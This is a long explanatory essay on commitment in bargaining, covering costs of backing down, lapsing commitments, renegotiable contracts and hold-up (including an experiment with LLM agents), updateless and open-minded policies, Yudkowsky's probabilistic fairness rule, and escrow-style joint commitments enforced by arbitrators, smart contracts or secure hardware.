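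If neither party could retreat within a round, any division could be an equilibrium. If they can retreat, even at a very high cost, only one division is an equilibrium when the negotiators know each other well. Strangers may take longer to agree. Suppose they expect to settle on 50–50 in the fourth round, a retreat costs 3 units per unit conceded, and each round of delay reduces the value by a tenth. Each must then demand at least about 73 in the first round, 66 in the second and 58 in the third. If either demanded less, the other could do better by accepting early or by forcing a concession. Extreme opening demands that soften over time can therefore be an equilibrium, although the delay wastes part of what the parties are dividing.

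Voters may punish a leader for retreating from a commitment, a union may dismiss its negotiator, and anyone may lose face. How a negotiator frames the retreat can matter as much as its size. During talks with the United States between 1985 and 1988, Canada publicly claimed sovereignty over the waters of its Arctic islands, which left it little room to compromise in front of its own public. In a later round, its negotiators avoided the issue of sovereignty. Dutta describes this as in effect a climbdown, but one that escaped the constraint of the public claim.

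According to Chlaß and Miettinen, models of this type typically predict agreement when everyone knows the costs of backing down and each party deliberately chooses whether to do so. Commitment then affects only how much each party gets. In Crawford's model, by contrast, the parties learn their costs only after making their demands, and they may fail to agree.

The cost of retreating therefore strongly affects bargaining power, and each party has a reason to raise its own. Higher costs also make mistakes more dangerous. If both parties demand 60 by mistake, either can retreat and keep 40 − 20 = 20 when the cost is 1 per unit. When the cost is 10 per unit, retreating would lose 160, so both stand firm and get nothing. People may not respond to this danger much. Chlaß and Miettinen report that in the experiment by Chen and colleagues where responders chose their own penalty, knowing about the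 proposer's commitment made no difference to what responders committed to.

### Commitments that wear off

Some commitments end without anyone deciding to back down. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) gives the example of a government that insists each country should cut its emissions in proportion to its emissions per person. If new evidence shows that its own emissions are much higher than it thought, the government loses its justification for holding out.

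*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that lapse at random, after which a party may commit again. The two sides begin with incompatible demands and reach agreement when one side's commitment lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments tend to lapse sooner. Negotiators who are more patient, more firmly committed or less averse to risk can expect larger shares.

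A simplified version shows why the speed of decay matters. Suppose each week's delay reduces the value of the 100 units by 1 per cent. A party whose commitment lapses can either accept the other's terms, or commit again and return to the standoff the following week. The party that is still committed therefore has to offer the other just enough to make returning to the standoff unattractive. If both commitments lapse in the same week, each party gets half on average.

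| Chance that each commitment lapses in a given week | Division when only one lapses | Each party's average, allowing for delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51–49 | 49.8 |
| 10% | 53–47 | 48.0 |
| 1% | 67–33 | 33.5 |
| 0.1% | 92–8 | 8.3 |

When commitments rarely lapse, a party that returns to the standoff will accept very little, because it expects to wait a long time for another chance. More frequent lapses shorten that wait, which makes the division more equal, and they also reduce the waste. Both sides would therefore like commitments to lapse quickly, but each would still like its own to last longer than the other's.

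Commitments can change each side's share even when they last only one round, as in Miettinen and Perea's model, or rarely bind, as in Tatur's. Miettinen and Perea also expect waste if commitments last beyond one round.

### One minute to reconsider

Random decay may end a standoff, but it won't save two drivers who are seconds from a crash. A proposed protocol called Boomerang gives them time to discover that their commitments clash, then gives each driver one chance to revoke the commitment or keep it.

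The parties make their commitments through a shared system that records when each one appeared. Three rules then apply.

1. Every commitment remains tentative for a fixed period, such as one minute, and nobody can shorten it.
2. During that minute, the party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. It reveals the decision only after its deadline, and the system checks that it matches what the party sealed.
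3. A party can make its decision depend on the other's only if its own deadline comes later.

Suppose each driver loses 100 in a crash, but if only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. One second after the start, A commits to staying on course. A second later, B makes the same commitment without having seen A's. With an ordinary device, they would now crash. Under Boomerang, B has the later deadline, so it can submit "withdraw if A keeps its commitment, and otherwise stay on course". A submits a decision to keep its commitment. When both decisions are revealed, A is bound to stay on course and B swerves.

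B's safe condition never does worse than a flat refusal to withdraw, because A can't see which one B has chosen. If A withdraws, B gains 10 either way, but if A doesn't, B loses 20 with the condition and 100 without it. A's best choice depends on what B has chosen. A loses 20 if it withdraws. If it keeps its commitment, it gains 10 if B has chosen the safe condition and loses 100 if B has flatly refused. A should therefore keep its commitment only if it is more than about 73 per cent confident that B has chosen the safe condition. The protocol relies on everyone coming to expect that the later party will yield.

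This arrangement could easily create new races. If a driver could end the waiting period early, both would hurry to do so. A driver who sealed a decision very quickly would also hint that it didn't intend to withdraw, so the protocol may have to refuse sealed decisions until part of the minute has passed. And if B could prove to A that it would never withdraw, A would have to give way. To prevent this, the protocol lets anyone who learns a final decision before the deadline cancel the commitment. B would be foolish to show A its decision, because A could then cancel B's commitment.

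The protocol prevents the crash, but the first driver to publish still gets the better outcome, so drivers still race to publish first. The protocol is meant to confine the race to that opening moment, after which a fast connection no longer helps.

The waiting period also gives the drivers time to look for something better than their hasty first commitments. B might suggest that both stop and that B publicly call A the tougher driver and pay A 1. A would then get 11 instead of 10, and B would lose only 1 instead of 20. But A has to decide whether to withdraw its first commitment before B's new offer becomes binding, and B could abandon the offer if A withdraws. A fourth rule therefore lets A make its earlier decision depend on B's later one, if B allows it.

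A can refuse this permission, since being able to react to B would make A's own commitment less credible. A could also refuse to get a better offer, and might wait too long. The protocol would therefore need a deadline for offers. It would also have to prevent circular conditions, in which A and B each wait for the other to decide.

Enforcement is probably the hardest part. A large blockchain such as Ethereum or an international body could run the delay. But a driver who wanted an immediate commitment could make it somewhere else, so the shared system would have to be much cheaper or more credible than the alternatives. The most important parties might adopt it first and penalise commitments made elsewhere. Smart contracts would be easier to police than leaders who publicly stake their reputations, and each party would prefer that the others punish offenders. Parties have more reason to join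 before they know who will be best at committing, since whoever already has the advantage would oppose the change.

Even among members, a driver could announce that it won't withdraw and then pay a reliable intermediary to seal that decision. The intermediary would keep the key, so nobody could verify the decision early and cancel the commitment. Others might still believe the announcement if the intermediary had a good record. A driver might also refuse to yield to build a fearsome reputation for later encounters. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this but also destroy reputations for keeping promises.

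### Reopening a contract by consent

Letting both parties release each other seems the safest way to loosen a commitment, since neither can lose its protection without agreeing. But one party may be unable to refuse.

Suppose a seller can adapt a machine for one buyer at a cost of $8,000. The machine is worth $10,000 to the buyer as it is and $22,000 once adapted, and it has no value to anyone else. Adapting it would create a net gain of $4,000. But if the parties settle the price afterwards, the buyer can offer $1,000. The seller accepts, because losing $7,000 is better than losing $8,000. A seller who expects this won't adapt the machine. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

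An option to buy at $15,000 can solve this problem. The buyer will use the option only if the seller has adapted the machine, so the seller adapts it and earns $7,000. This works if the parties can't trade on any other terms. If the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer, it will again offer $1,000 after the seller has spent the money, and the seller will again accept, giving up the protection of the option price.

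In October 2026, *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The models played 1,440 single-sale games under five arrangements. The human figures come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz with the same basic structure.

| Arrangement | Human pairs in which the seller invested | AI pairs in which the seller invested |
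|---|---|---|
| No contract, and the buyer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| The same, with $15,000 mentioned as a usual price | – | 0% |
| Sale at $15,000 whether or not the seller adapts | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at $15,000, or the buyer makes a new offer | 67.2% | 0% |
| Option at $15,000, with no other sale allowed | 90.9% | 100% |

Hoppe and Schmitz suggested that people treat a contract as a reference point for what each side deserves, even when they can renegotiate it. The AI sellers were right not to rely on this. When the researchers separately asked the two models what they would offer, as buyers, for an adapted machine worth $22,000, neither ever offered more than $1,000.

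The researchers had told the models to maximise profit, but the sellers made the same investment choices in a second experiment without that instruction. The sellers also didn't adapt the machine whenever they saw a binding option. In 48 games with different numbers, the buyer would have used the option even on an unadapted machine, so adapting it would only have added to the seller's costs, and no seller adapted it.

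In a separate test, the models played a buyer who had to decide how much to invest. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol invested only when they could also set the price, and always chose a level that maximised their payoff. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, often did worse when they set the price. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the most, mainly because it offered the seller far more than it needed to.

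Models and people behaved very differently, though the two experiments also used different incentives and instructions. Each game was a one-off, so a buyer had no reason to worry about its reputation. Two companies whose agents trade every week might do better with a renegotiable contract, because a buyer that exploited one investment would discourage the next.

### How much loosening can a promise survive?

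A promise can prevent war even if it might lapse. In the two-period war example, the declining side keeps the peace if it can expect more than 50 units tomorrow. The rising side promises 60. If the promise lapses, the declining side can expect between 20 and 40, depending on how the two then bargain. Even if that figure is 20, the promise prevents war as long as the chance of a lapse is below 25 per cent.

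A cost of backing down can also protect a promise, but only if it exceeds the gain from breaking the promise. The buyer of the adapted machine saves up to $15,000 by reopening the price, so a fee of more than $15,000 on any renegotiated sale would stop it. This works only if the seller cannot waive the fee, because it would do so for the same reason that it accepts the $1,000. The parties could make the fee payable to a third party, as in Schelling's house-buying example, but they might then offer that third party something to cancel it.

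A contract that nobody can reopen can prevent a sale that would help both parties. Suppose the adaptation might go badly, leaving a machine worth only $12,000 to the buyer. The buyer won't pay $15,000 for it, and under a strict option the parties can't agree on a lower price. With a renegotiable option, the seller doesn't adapt the machine and the parties trade the ordinary one, worth $10,000. The strict option creates more value on average only if the chance of a bad result is below about 18 per cent. At 10 per cent it is worth $11,800 to the two parties together, and at 30 per cent only $7,400.

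A waiting period damages promises less than renegotiation does, because the recipient can usually wait until the promise becomes binding. The seller can start work after the minute is up and lose almost nothing. The delay matters more to Fearon's gunslingers, who may need a promise of peace immediately.

This suggests giving parties longer to withdraw demands than to withdraw promises. But whoever ran such a system would have to distinguish demands from promises, and a single contract can contain both. For example, if A binds itself to sell B a machine for $15,000 and to destroy the machine if B offers less, A has both promised B a price and demanded that B offer no less.

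## Can an agent bind itself in advance to be reasonable?

A shared system that treats demands and promises differently needs someone to run it. Without one, an agent could instead bind itself before any bargaining starts, by choosing a policy for dealing with every demand it might face and then keeping to it. If the policy is firm enough, nobody gains by bullying the agent, and if it is also fair, the agent makes no excessive demands of its own.

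### Choosing a plan before the facts come in

A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows why an agent might want such a policy. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, B can pay $100 and gets nothing in return. If it lands tails, B receives $1,000, but only if B would have paid after heads. If B waits to decide until it sees heads, paying looks pointless, so B would keep the $100 and therefore get nothing after tails. If B commits before the toss to paying after heads, its expected gain is 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450.

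An agent with an *updateless policy* pays after heads because it keeps to the plan that looked best before the toss. It can still act on what it learns. For example, its plan might be to press a red button if a light turns red and a blue button if the light turns blue. But it doesn't choose a new plan when it learns something that makes the old one unpleasant.

Committing to a plan in advance can make an agent immune to threats in bargaining. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes a game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who can predict her whole plan. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If she plans to swerve whenever the other driver stays on course, that driver stays on course and she gets −1. If she plans to stay on course whatever happens, the other driver swerves to avoid a crash and she gets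 0.

In the same way, B could plan to refuse anything less than 50 of the 100 units. If A foresees this, its best demand is 50. But such a rigid plan works badly when the parties disagree even slightly about what is fair. *Ultimatum game*, an article on take-it-or-leave-it offers, points out that two agents could both end up with nothing if one thinks a fair share of $10 is $5 and the other thinks it is $4.99.

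### Refusing one time in six

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a softer rule in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two players in a four-round prisoner's dilemma get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. A player who considers 12–12 fair should refuse a deal that gives it 9 points and the other player 14, since otherwise nobody would offer it anything better. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other player, because the other player would have got more from the fair deal and so gains nothing by pushing for the unfair one.

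A later version has a party accept or reject an unfair offer at random, which helps when it can only say yes or no. *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates this for a 60–40 split. If B thinks 50–50 is fair and A demands 60, B accepts with a probability slightly below 50/60, or about 83 per cent. A then gets slightly less than 50 on average, so A would have done better to ask for 50.

| A's demand | Chance that B accepts (just under) | A's average (just under) | B's average | Average waste |
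|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| 70 | 71% | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| 90 | 56% | 50 | 6 | 44 |

If A and B disagree about whether A should get 50 or 60, they waste about 17 per cent of the units on average. If both were rigid, they would waste everything. B does worse than A in the last three rows, but *Ultimatum game* explains that the rule is meant to stop A from profiting by offering B less than a fair share, not to equalise their payoffs. The students in Jena may have restrained each other similarly by refusing greedy demands out of spite, though they didn't calculate how often to refuse.

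B could waste less if it were able to destroy part of A's share. A reply to Yudkowsky's 2013 post suggests that each party should get the share that the other considers fair for it. If A thinks 60–40 is fair and B thinks 50–50 is, A gets 50, B gets 40, and they waste only 10 units. But A would get 50 whatever split it claimed was fair, so it could reduce B's payoff without losing anything itself. Other readers therefore preferred Yudkowsky's version, in which a greedy party always loses at least a little.

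Once A has demanded 60, B would rather take the remaining 40 than risk getting nothing. B can therefore make its refusals credible only with an updateless policy or a commitment device, such as a program that draws a random number and answers A on B's behalf.

The rule is also less neutral than it sounds. Without it, a purely calculating B would accept almost any offer, so the parties would always agree. Adopting the rule then raises B's share from almost nothing to 50 without preventing any conflict. The rule saves value only if B would otherwise have refused outright.

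### What B has to know

The right chance of refusal depends on how much A would lose from deadlock. If B considers F units a fair share for A, and deadlock is worth a to A, then B should accept a demand for d units with a probability just below

(F − a)/(d − a).

When deadlock is terrible for A, B rarely has to refuse to give way. Suppose that in Chicken each driver loses 1,000 in a crash, a driver gains 1 if only the other swerves, and both consider 0 a fair result. If B refuses to swerve in about one in 1,001 encounters with a driver who won't give way, that driver averages 0. If B refuses slightly more often, the bullying driver loses on average.

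If deadlock instead leads to a fight worth 40 units to A, B can accept a demand for 55 only 67 per cent of the time. If B wrongly believes that A would get nothing from deadlock, B accepts about 91 per cent of the time and A averages 53.6, more than its fair share. A may therefore want to look weaker than it is, unless B thinks that a stronger party deserves a larger share. Usually the temptation is to exaggerate one's strength. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, advises against giving in at all when an agent knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs.

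A can also get around the rule by asking twice. Suppose A demands 90, and B accepts with 55 per cent probability. If B refuses, A offers an even split, which B accepts. A averages 0.55 × 90 + 0.45 × 50 = 72 units. B could prevent this by treating every refusal as final, but it would then lose some good deals. As one reader of Samin's post noted, a party may return with a better offer because its alternatives turned out worse than it thought. B may be unable to tell such an offer from a bargaining tactic.

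Another tactic is to send a representative who has no authority to negotiate, as companies do with some customer-service staff. Arguing with such a person is as useless as arguing with a boulder. Nobody would crash into a real boulder on principle, so a bully has a reason to resemble one. Samin replies that an agent should give way to natural boulders but resist those that someone created to influence it. To do this, the agent has to find out where a demand came from, which a bully has good reason to hide.

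### Must others be able to see the policy?

B's refusals deter A only if A expects them. Suppose some parties accept any demand, and A can't tell which ones. A might then demand 90, hoping to be facing one of them. To make this unprofitable, the parties that follow Yudkowsky's rule have to refuse more often.

| Share of parties that accept anything | Highest acceptance rate that deters a demand for 60 | Highest acceptance rate that deters a demand for 90 |
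|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 56% |
| 5% | 82% | 53% |
| 20% | 79% | 44% |
| 50% | 67% | 11% |

If more than 56 per cent of parties accept any offer, the others can't deter a demand for 90 even by refusing it every time. In the discussion of the 2013 post, Yudkowsky made the general point that the penalty for greed must outweigh the gains from a few exploitable agents.

B can avoid suffering for other parties' weakness if A can see B's policy. But a policy that involves chance is hard to recognise from behaviour. A party that follows the rule would accept ten demands for 60 in a row about 16 per cent of the time, so even ten acceptances wouldn't prove that it always gives in. Samin suggests publishing statistics about how one acted in similar situations. An AI agent could instead publish the program that makes its decisions, provided others can check that it uses that program.

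### Whose idea of fairness?

An agent can follow Yudkowsky's rule with any idea of fairness, including a very greedy one. Suppose A sincerely believes that it deserves 90 of the 100 units, B believes in an even split, and both follow the rule. If A demands 90, B accepts just under 56 per cent of the time. If B demands 50, A considers this unfair, because it gives B 40 extra units, and accepts just under 20 per cent of the time.

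| Who makes the demand | Chance of agreement | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demands 90 | 56% | 50 | 5.6 |
| B demands 50 | 20% | 10 | 10 |

If B cares only about its expected payoff, it will let A have 90, because a certain 10 units is slightly more than it can expect from demanding 50. A's "reasonable" policy therefore has the same effect on such an opponent as a demand for 90.

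Yudkowsky acknowledges this gap in his 2013 post. He assumes a "magical" definition of a fair outcome and asks how an agent should act once it has one. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which states the idea mathematically, also starts by giving each player a set of outcomes that the player considers fair.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call a rule *impartial* if swapping the parties' names makes no difference to it (*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, 2021). When two parties are in identical positions and can split a prize or toss a coin for it, every impartial rule treats them equally, so A could not use one to defend a claim to 90. But impartial rules can disagree widely when the parties' positions differ. Suppose each unit is worth $1 to A and $9 to B, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

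| Rule | A's units | B's units | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the values equal | 90 | 10 | $90 | $90 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 50 | 50 | $50 | $450 |
| Maximise the total value | 0 | 100 | $0 | $900 |

A could now defend a claim to 90 units, and B could defend a claim to all 100. Each could cite a principle they might also accept if their positions were reversed. Better information wouldn't settle the dispute, because they already agree on what each unit is worth. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the same point about AI agents, which can disagree about whether an outcome is fair or exploitative even when everyone's payoffs are transparent. The two opponents of bullying in Kokotajlo's example go to war for this reason.

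Stastny and colleagues tested the problem by training small learning agents separately and then having them play together. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, where only one outcome counts as cooperation, the agents usually cooperated. In games with several defensible outcomes, they did slightly worse if their training had used the same idea of fairness and much worse if it had used different ones. In a game about collecting coins, some agents treated an opponent's attempt to follow another impartial rule as cheating and punished it.

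One proposed remedy is to give an agent a list of acceptable rules instead of just one. If the agent notices that its opponent is following a different rule, it picks again from its list. In a simple test game, such agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common.

But this flexibility can be exploited. If one agent accepts two rules and the other accepts only one of them, they always end up with the stubborn agent's rule. Each agent therefore has a reason to shorten its list if it expects the other to keep a longer one. If both do so, they may again have no rule in common. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between avoiding conflict and avoiding exploitation as fundamental. Their agents also knew each other's payoffs, which real negotiators often don't.

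### A race between starting beliefs

Even if two agents agree about fairness, they have to choose their policies using their initial beliefs. Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that this reproduces the commitment race. Like an agent that promises to yield, one that responds to what others do avoids crashes but is easier to exploit. No rule can tell every agent how far to respond, because the best answer depends on what each agent believes about the others.

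Suppose A and B are each initially 80 per cent sure that the other will wait and be flexible. In the 100-unit game, committing to 70 is then worth 0.8 × 70 = 56 on average, while waiting is worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46. Both therefore adopt a policy of demanding 70 whatever they learn, and both get nothing. An ordinary agent that discovered the other's commitment before making its own would settle for 30, but these agents have decided in advance to ignore that discovery.

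Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never has a reason to avoid information, because it responds to each new fact in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed with this description but said that the problem remains. The past self still has to decide which facts should affect the agent's behaviour, and agents with different starting beliefs may make incompatible choices.

Soto also did not accept that sufficiently intelligent agents would surely find a way to coordinate. Greater intelligence helps an agent beat a human at Go, but not a copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing a copy, because smarter agents can get better both at cooperating and at getting a little more for themselves. Soto acknowledged that the ability to cooperate might grow much faster, but saw this as an extra assumption that needs its own defence.

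Another reader proposed a compromise: agents would use everything they work out by thinking but not change their policies in response to what they observe. They would then have no reason to avoid thinking, which might stop them from committing too hastily. Soto's main objection was that everyone would have to follow the same convention. An agent that expected others to respond to whatever they worked out could still gain by committing before thinking things through.

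Several readers suggested versions of Yudkowsky's rule, such as holding course often enough that a bully would wish it had cooperated. But the bully might also have a policy, such as punishing anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from its own. In the discussion of Samin's post, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk described a symmetry between the two sides, in which the target wants a policy of ignoring threats so that others won't make them, and the threatener wants one of ignoring resistance so that others will give in. The target may have some advantage, such as potential victims' ability to cooperate with each other, but other differences could favour the threatener.

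These objections show that updateless agents can end up in conflict, but not that they often will. Soto thought that most strategic reasoning is probably safe in practice, and that practical solutions might nearly eliminate the problem, though he wasn't sure he was that optimistic. The likelihood of conflict depends largely on what AI systems believe when they first choose a policy, and whether they choose one before they have had time to correct the strangest of those beliefs.

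### Keeping an open mind

An agent's starting beliefs can also leave out an important possibility. Suppose Alice plans to stay on course whatever happens, because she expects every driver to predict this and swerve. She has never considered that a driver might stay on course regardless of what she plans. Macé and colleagues call such a driver "crazy". Alice first thinks of this possibility when the approaching car doesn't swerve.

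If Alice revised her beliefs in the usual way, she would conclude that this driver must be crazy, and she would swerve. But a normal predictor would foresee this and stay on course too. If she ignored the new possibility, she would crash into every crazy driver, however common they were.

Macé and colleagues propose *open-minded updatelessness* as an alternative. Alice asks what probability she should have assigned to a crazy driver at the start, before she saw this one. She then follows the plan that would have been best given that probability.

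| Chance of a crazy driver, judged from the start | Always stay on course | Swerve if the other driver doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10% | −1 | −1 |
| 20% | −2 | −1 |

At 5 per cent, Alice stays on course, even though she can expect a crash because a normal predictor would already have swerved. She accepts the crash because her plan protects her from the other 95 per cent of drivers. At 20 per cent, she swerves.

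An exploiter can take advantage of this. If Alice would swerve at 20 per cent, a normal predictor can stay on course, which makes her think of crazy drivers and give way. She then gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by stubbornly staying on course. Macé and colleagues also define a version that refuses to change its plan whenever a change would make it exploitable. That version of Alice would always stay on course and get −2 on average instead of −1. No version can both always avoid exploitation and always follow the best plan. Macé and colleagues prefer the one that is sometimes exploitable.

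In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that, in its own judgment, an open-minded agent doesn't give up expected value, because it now thinks its original beliefs were incomplete. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) also defended the approach (UDT stands for updateless decision theory).

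Open-mindedness could help with disagreements about fairness. Suppose B has only considered an even split of the units, and A demands 90 of them because it thinks fairness means that both parties receive equal value. A closed-minded B would treat A as a bully, while an open-minded B could ask what policy it would have chosen if it had known from the start that some parties sincerely hold A's view. It might then refuse such parties less often, but a party that didn't hold the view could profit by explaining it to B.

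B may eventually want to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest three reasons: keeping an open mind may take more computation, B may fear that it will come to hold beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or other agents may respond better to a closed-minded policy. For example, a fixed policy is easier to simulate, which can make it a more effective commitment. B would then have to decide when to close its mind without knowing which ideas it had yet to consider.

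## Can both sides agree to be bound together?

An agent that chooses its policy alone has to guess what others will choose, and policies based on reasonable guesses can still clash. The parties could instead bind themselves together with an *escrow-style device*. Each party signs a joint plan, which binds nobody until everyone has signed. A third party or a program then enforces it.

Binding both sides together is an old idea. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, mention Julius Caesar's account of the Belgic tribes, who exchanged hostages when they allied against Rome. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) studies a modern version in which investors put down deposits instead of hostages and let a program move the money according to what each of them does. Such programs can sustain efficient outcomes that would not be stable if the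 investors acted separately.

### What a veto changes

Suppose A signs a plan that gives it 70 of the 100 units. With an ordinary commitment device, B would have to choose between 30 and nothing. Here, B can leave the plan unsigned and propose a 50–50 split, which A is still free to sign. Signing first gives A no advantage, because its signature has no effect without B's.

The veto also protects what each party could expect without a commitment device. If a fifth of their negotiations would fail, leaving each with an average of 40 units, neither has a reason to sign a plan that gives it less. A reliable plan can share out all 100 units, so both can gain from any split between 60–40 and 40–60.

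Requiring consent can also make cooperation possible. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie's result that players in the prisoner's dilemma still fail to cooperate when each can promise payments without the other's agreement. Later designs therefore often let a contract take effect only after the players accept it.

The drawback is that one unwilling party can block a deal. Tewolde and colleagues point out that mutual refusal remains an equilibrium under both their contracts and their mediators. But this equilibrium is fragile, because if a plan is better for A than no deal, A loses nothing by signing it, even if B refuses. The language models in their experiment seldom got stuck this way. In most of the games, at least one proposed contract or mediator won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and the models accepted the winning contracts even more often. Two of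 the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, delegated their decisions to a mediator less consistently.

### Agents that learn to sign

Software agents can also learn to use such a device by trial and error. Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, gave their agents three decisions in each round:

1. Each agent announces the action it proposes to take.
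2. Each agent sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects them as a single plan.
3. If everyone accepts, the system carries out the plan. Otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely.

No agent has to reveal its program, and there are no circular conditions like those of the two shops that promised to undercut each other. Each agent learned to maximise its own long-term reward, taking into account how a proposal would affect the others' willingness to accept.

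In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time. Without an agreement, their probability of cooperating fell to zero, so the training had not made them less selfish. They also learned to accept plans in which they would defect while their partner cooperated, and to reject the reverse, so the partner's veto prevented exploitation.

Agents that learned independently without the device ended up defecting. So did agents that could agree on payments, although binding payments worked best for Tewolde and colleagues' language models. A language model can write a sensible contract on its first attempt, while these simpler agents had to find one by chance that everybody would accept.

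Zhu and colleagues also tried a game in which, if one player pressed ahead while the other held back, the first gained 2 points and the other lost 1. Any other combination gave both nothing. No plan for a single round could benefit both players. When they could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, so each gained 1 point every two rounds. In another game, groups of up to ten agents decided whether to contribute to a common fund, and they accepted the joint plan more than 99 per cent of the time.

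The training for that last result penalized proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting alone. The penalty helps agents find a good agreement, but a company training its own negotiator might prefer to leave it out. The games also had obvious even-handed solutions. The experiments therefore show that selfish agents can learn to bind themselves jointly, but provide little evidence of how they would divide a gain when each wanted a different split.

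### Who could enforce the plan?

In these experiments, the simulated environment enforced every agreement. Real AI systems would need something else they all trusted. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys the options for a world with several powerful AI systems and no authority above them. Ideally, the systems would read each other's designs, but Leskelä doubts this will work if the systems are as large and messy as today's trained networks.

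They might instead jointly build an *arbitrator*, a far more capable system whose only task is to judge whether each party intends to keep its commitments. If all the parties oversee its construction, none can easily bias it in secret. They may also find it more acceptable than a ruler, because it verifies commitments but doesn't punish anyone.

The arbitrator's main weakness is the amount of resources it would need. People still cannot fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, so even a much more intelligent arbitrator might struggle to read a complex mind. It would have to look for clues in a party's history and for inconsistencies in its behaviour. It would also have to keep growing as the parties became more capable, and the agreements it made possible might not justify the resources it used. Leskelä suggests that the parties might need it only during an unstable early period,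 until they had made their most valuable agreements.

A network of trust could take less effort. Suppose A and B trust each other because they share many components, and B and C trust each other because of their history. A and C can then verify an agreement through B. But such links depend largely on accidents of design and history, and a chain becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each link is 90 per cent reliable, a chain of five is about 59 per cent reliable.

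B also gains bargaining power from its position. One standard formula, the Myerson value, gives a larger share to parties that connect others. If A and C can create 100 units together but can communicate credibly only through B, the formula gives each of the three a third. If A and C trusted each other directly, they would get 50 each.

Blockchains let parties avoid relying on any single intermediary. The parties send deposits to a smart contract, which starts only when it has received all of them and otherwise returns the money after a deadline. But the contract may still have to verify whether a party did something elsewhere, such as run an agreed AI model. Sun and colleagues describe two approaches. A party can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the right program. In 2023, producing such a proof for a network the size of GPT-2 took 10 to 20 times as long as running the network. Alternatively,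 others can watch for violations and penalise them, which is less demanding but fails when a party gains more from cheating than it loses to the penalty. One such exploit caused a loss of $20 million.

The participant who decides the order of transactions is another weak point, because it can see a commitment before it takes effect, simulate the result, and insert a profitable transaction of its own just before or after. A party might also flood the network so that nobody else's commitment arrives in time. If the contract relies on a mediator to report what happened, someone may bribe the mediator, perhaps without any single victim being able to prove it.

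Secure hardware could keep such information private. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer chip that runs a program without letting even the computer's owner read or alter it. The chip also produces a cryptographic certificate showing others which program is running. *Conditional Recall* reports that this protection slows AI models by at most 7 per cent on recent NVIDIA chips.

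This hardware can also make an agent forget, so it could serve as the secure box that DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested for inspecting secrets. Two countries on the brink of war could each send an AI agent to examine the other's weapons. The agents would agree on terms, and the hardware would then delete everything else from the agents' memory.

The weak point is the hardware, which can leak information. Researchers have extracted secrets from such chips by measuring how long operations take or which parts of memory a program uses. A leak of military secrets could be worse than no inspection, because the enemy would then know the inspected side's vulnerabilities.

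Leskelä observes that if verifying a commitment takes effort from both sides, promises are easier to make credible than threats. A customer will help a supplier prove it intends to deliver, but a victim has little reason to help an extortionist prove it intends to do harm. Leskelä compares the extortionist to a kidnapper who tries to hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages.

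Simple automatic devices are an exception because they can make a destructive threat obvious without the victim's help. Smart contracts may become another exception as AI systems get better at reading them. The effort needed to verify a threat protects potential victims only while it is substantial.

### Two contracts for one sale

An escrow-style device that works well on its own can still fail if its members can make commitments outside it. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game *Stackelberg resilient* if letting the players make such commitments, in any order, does not change its equilibrium payoffs. Like Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, they treated an outside commitment as a cut in the game tree. They tested two contracts that let a buyer and a seller trade without trusting each other.

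Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari designed the first contract for digital goods. In a slightly simplified form, it works like this:

1. The seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the file and puts down a deposit.
2. The buyer pays the price into the contract and adds a deposit.
3. The seller sends a file.
4. The buyer accepts it or disputes it. If the buyer accepts, the seller gets the price and both get their deposits back.
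5. If the buyer disputes it, the program checks the file against the fingerprint. If they match, the seller is paid and the buyer loses the deposit. If they don't, the buyer gets a full refund and the seller loses the deposit.

Suppose the price is 60, the file is worth 100 to the buyer, each deposit is 20, and sending the file costs the seller nothing.

| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Right file, buyer accepts | 40 | 60 |
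| Right file, buyer disputes | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong file, buyer accepts | −60 | 60 |
| Wrong file, buyer disputes | 0 | −20 |

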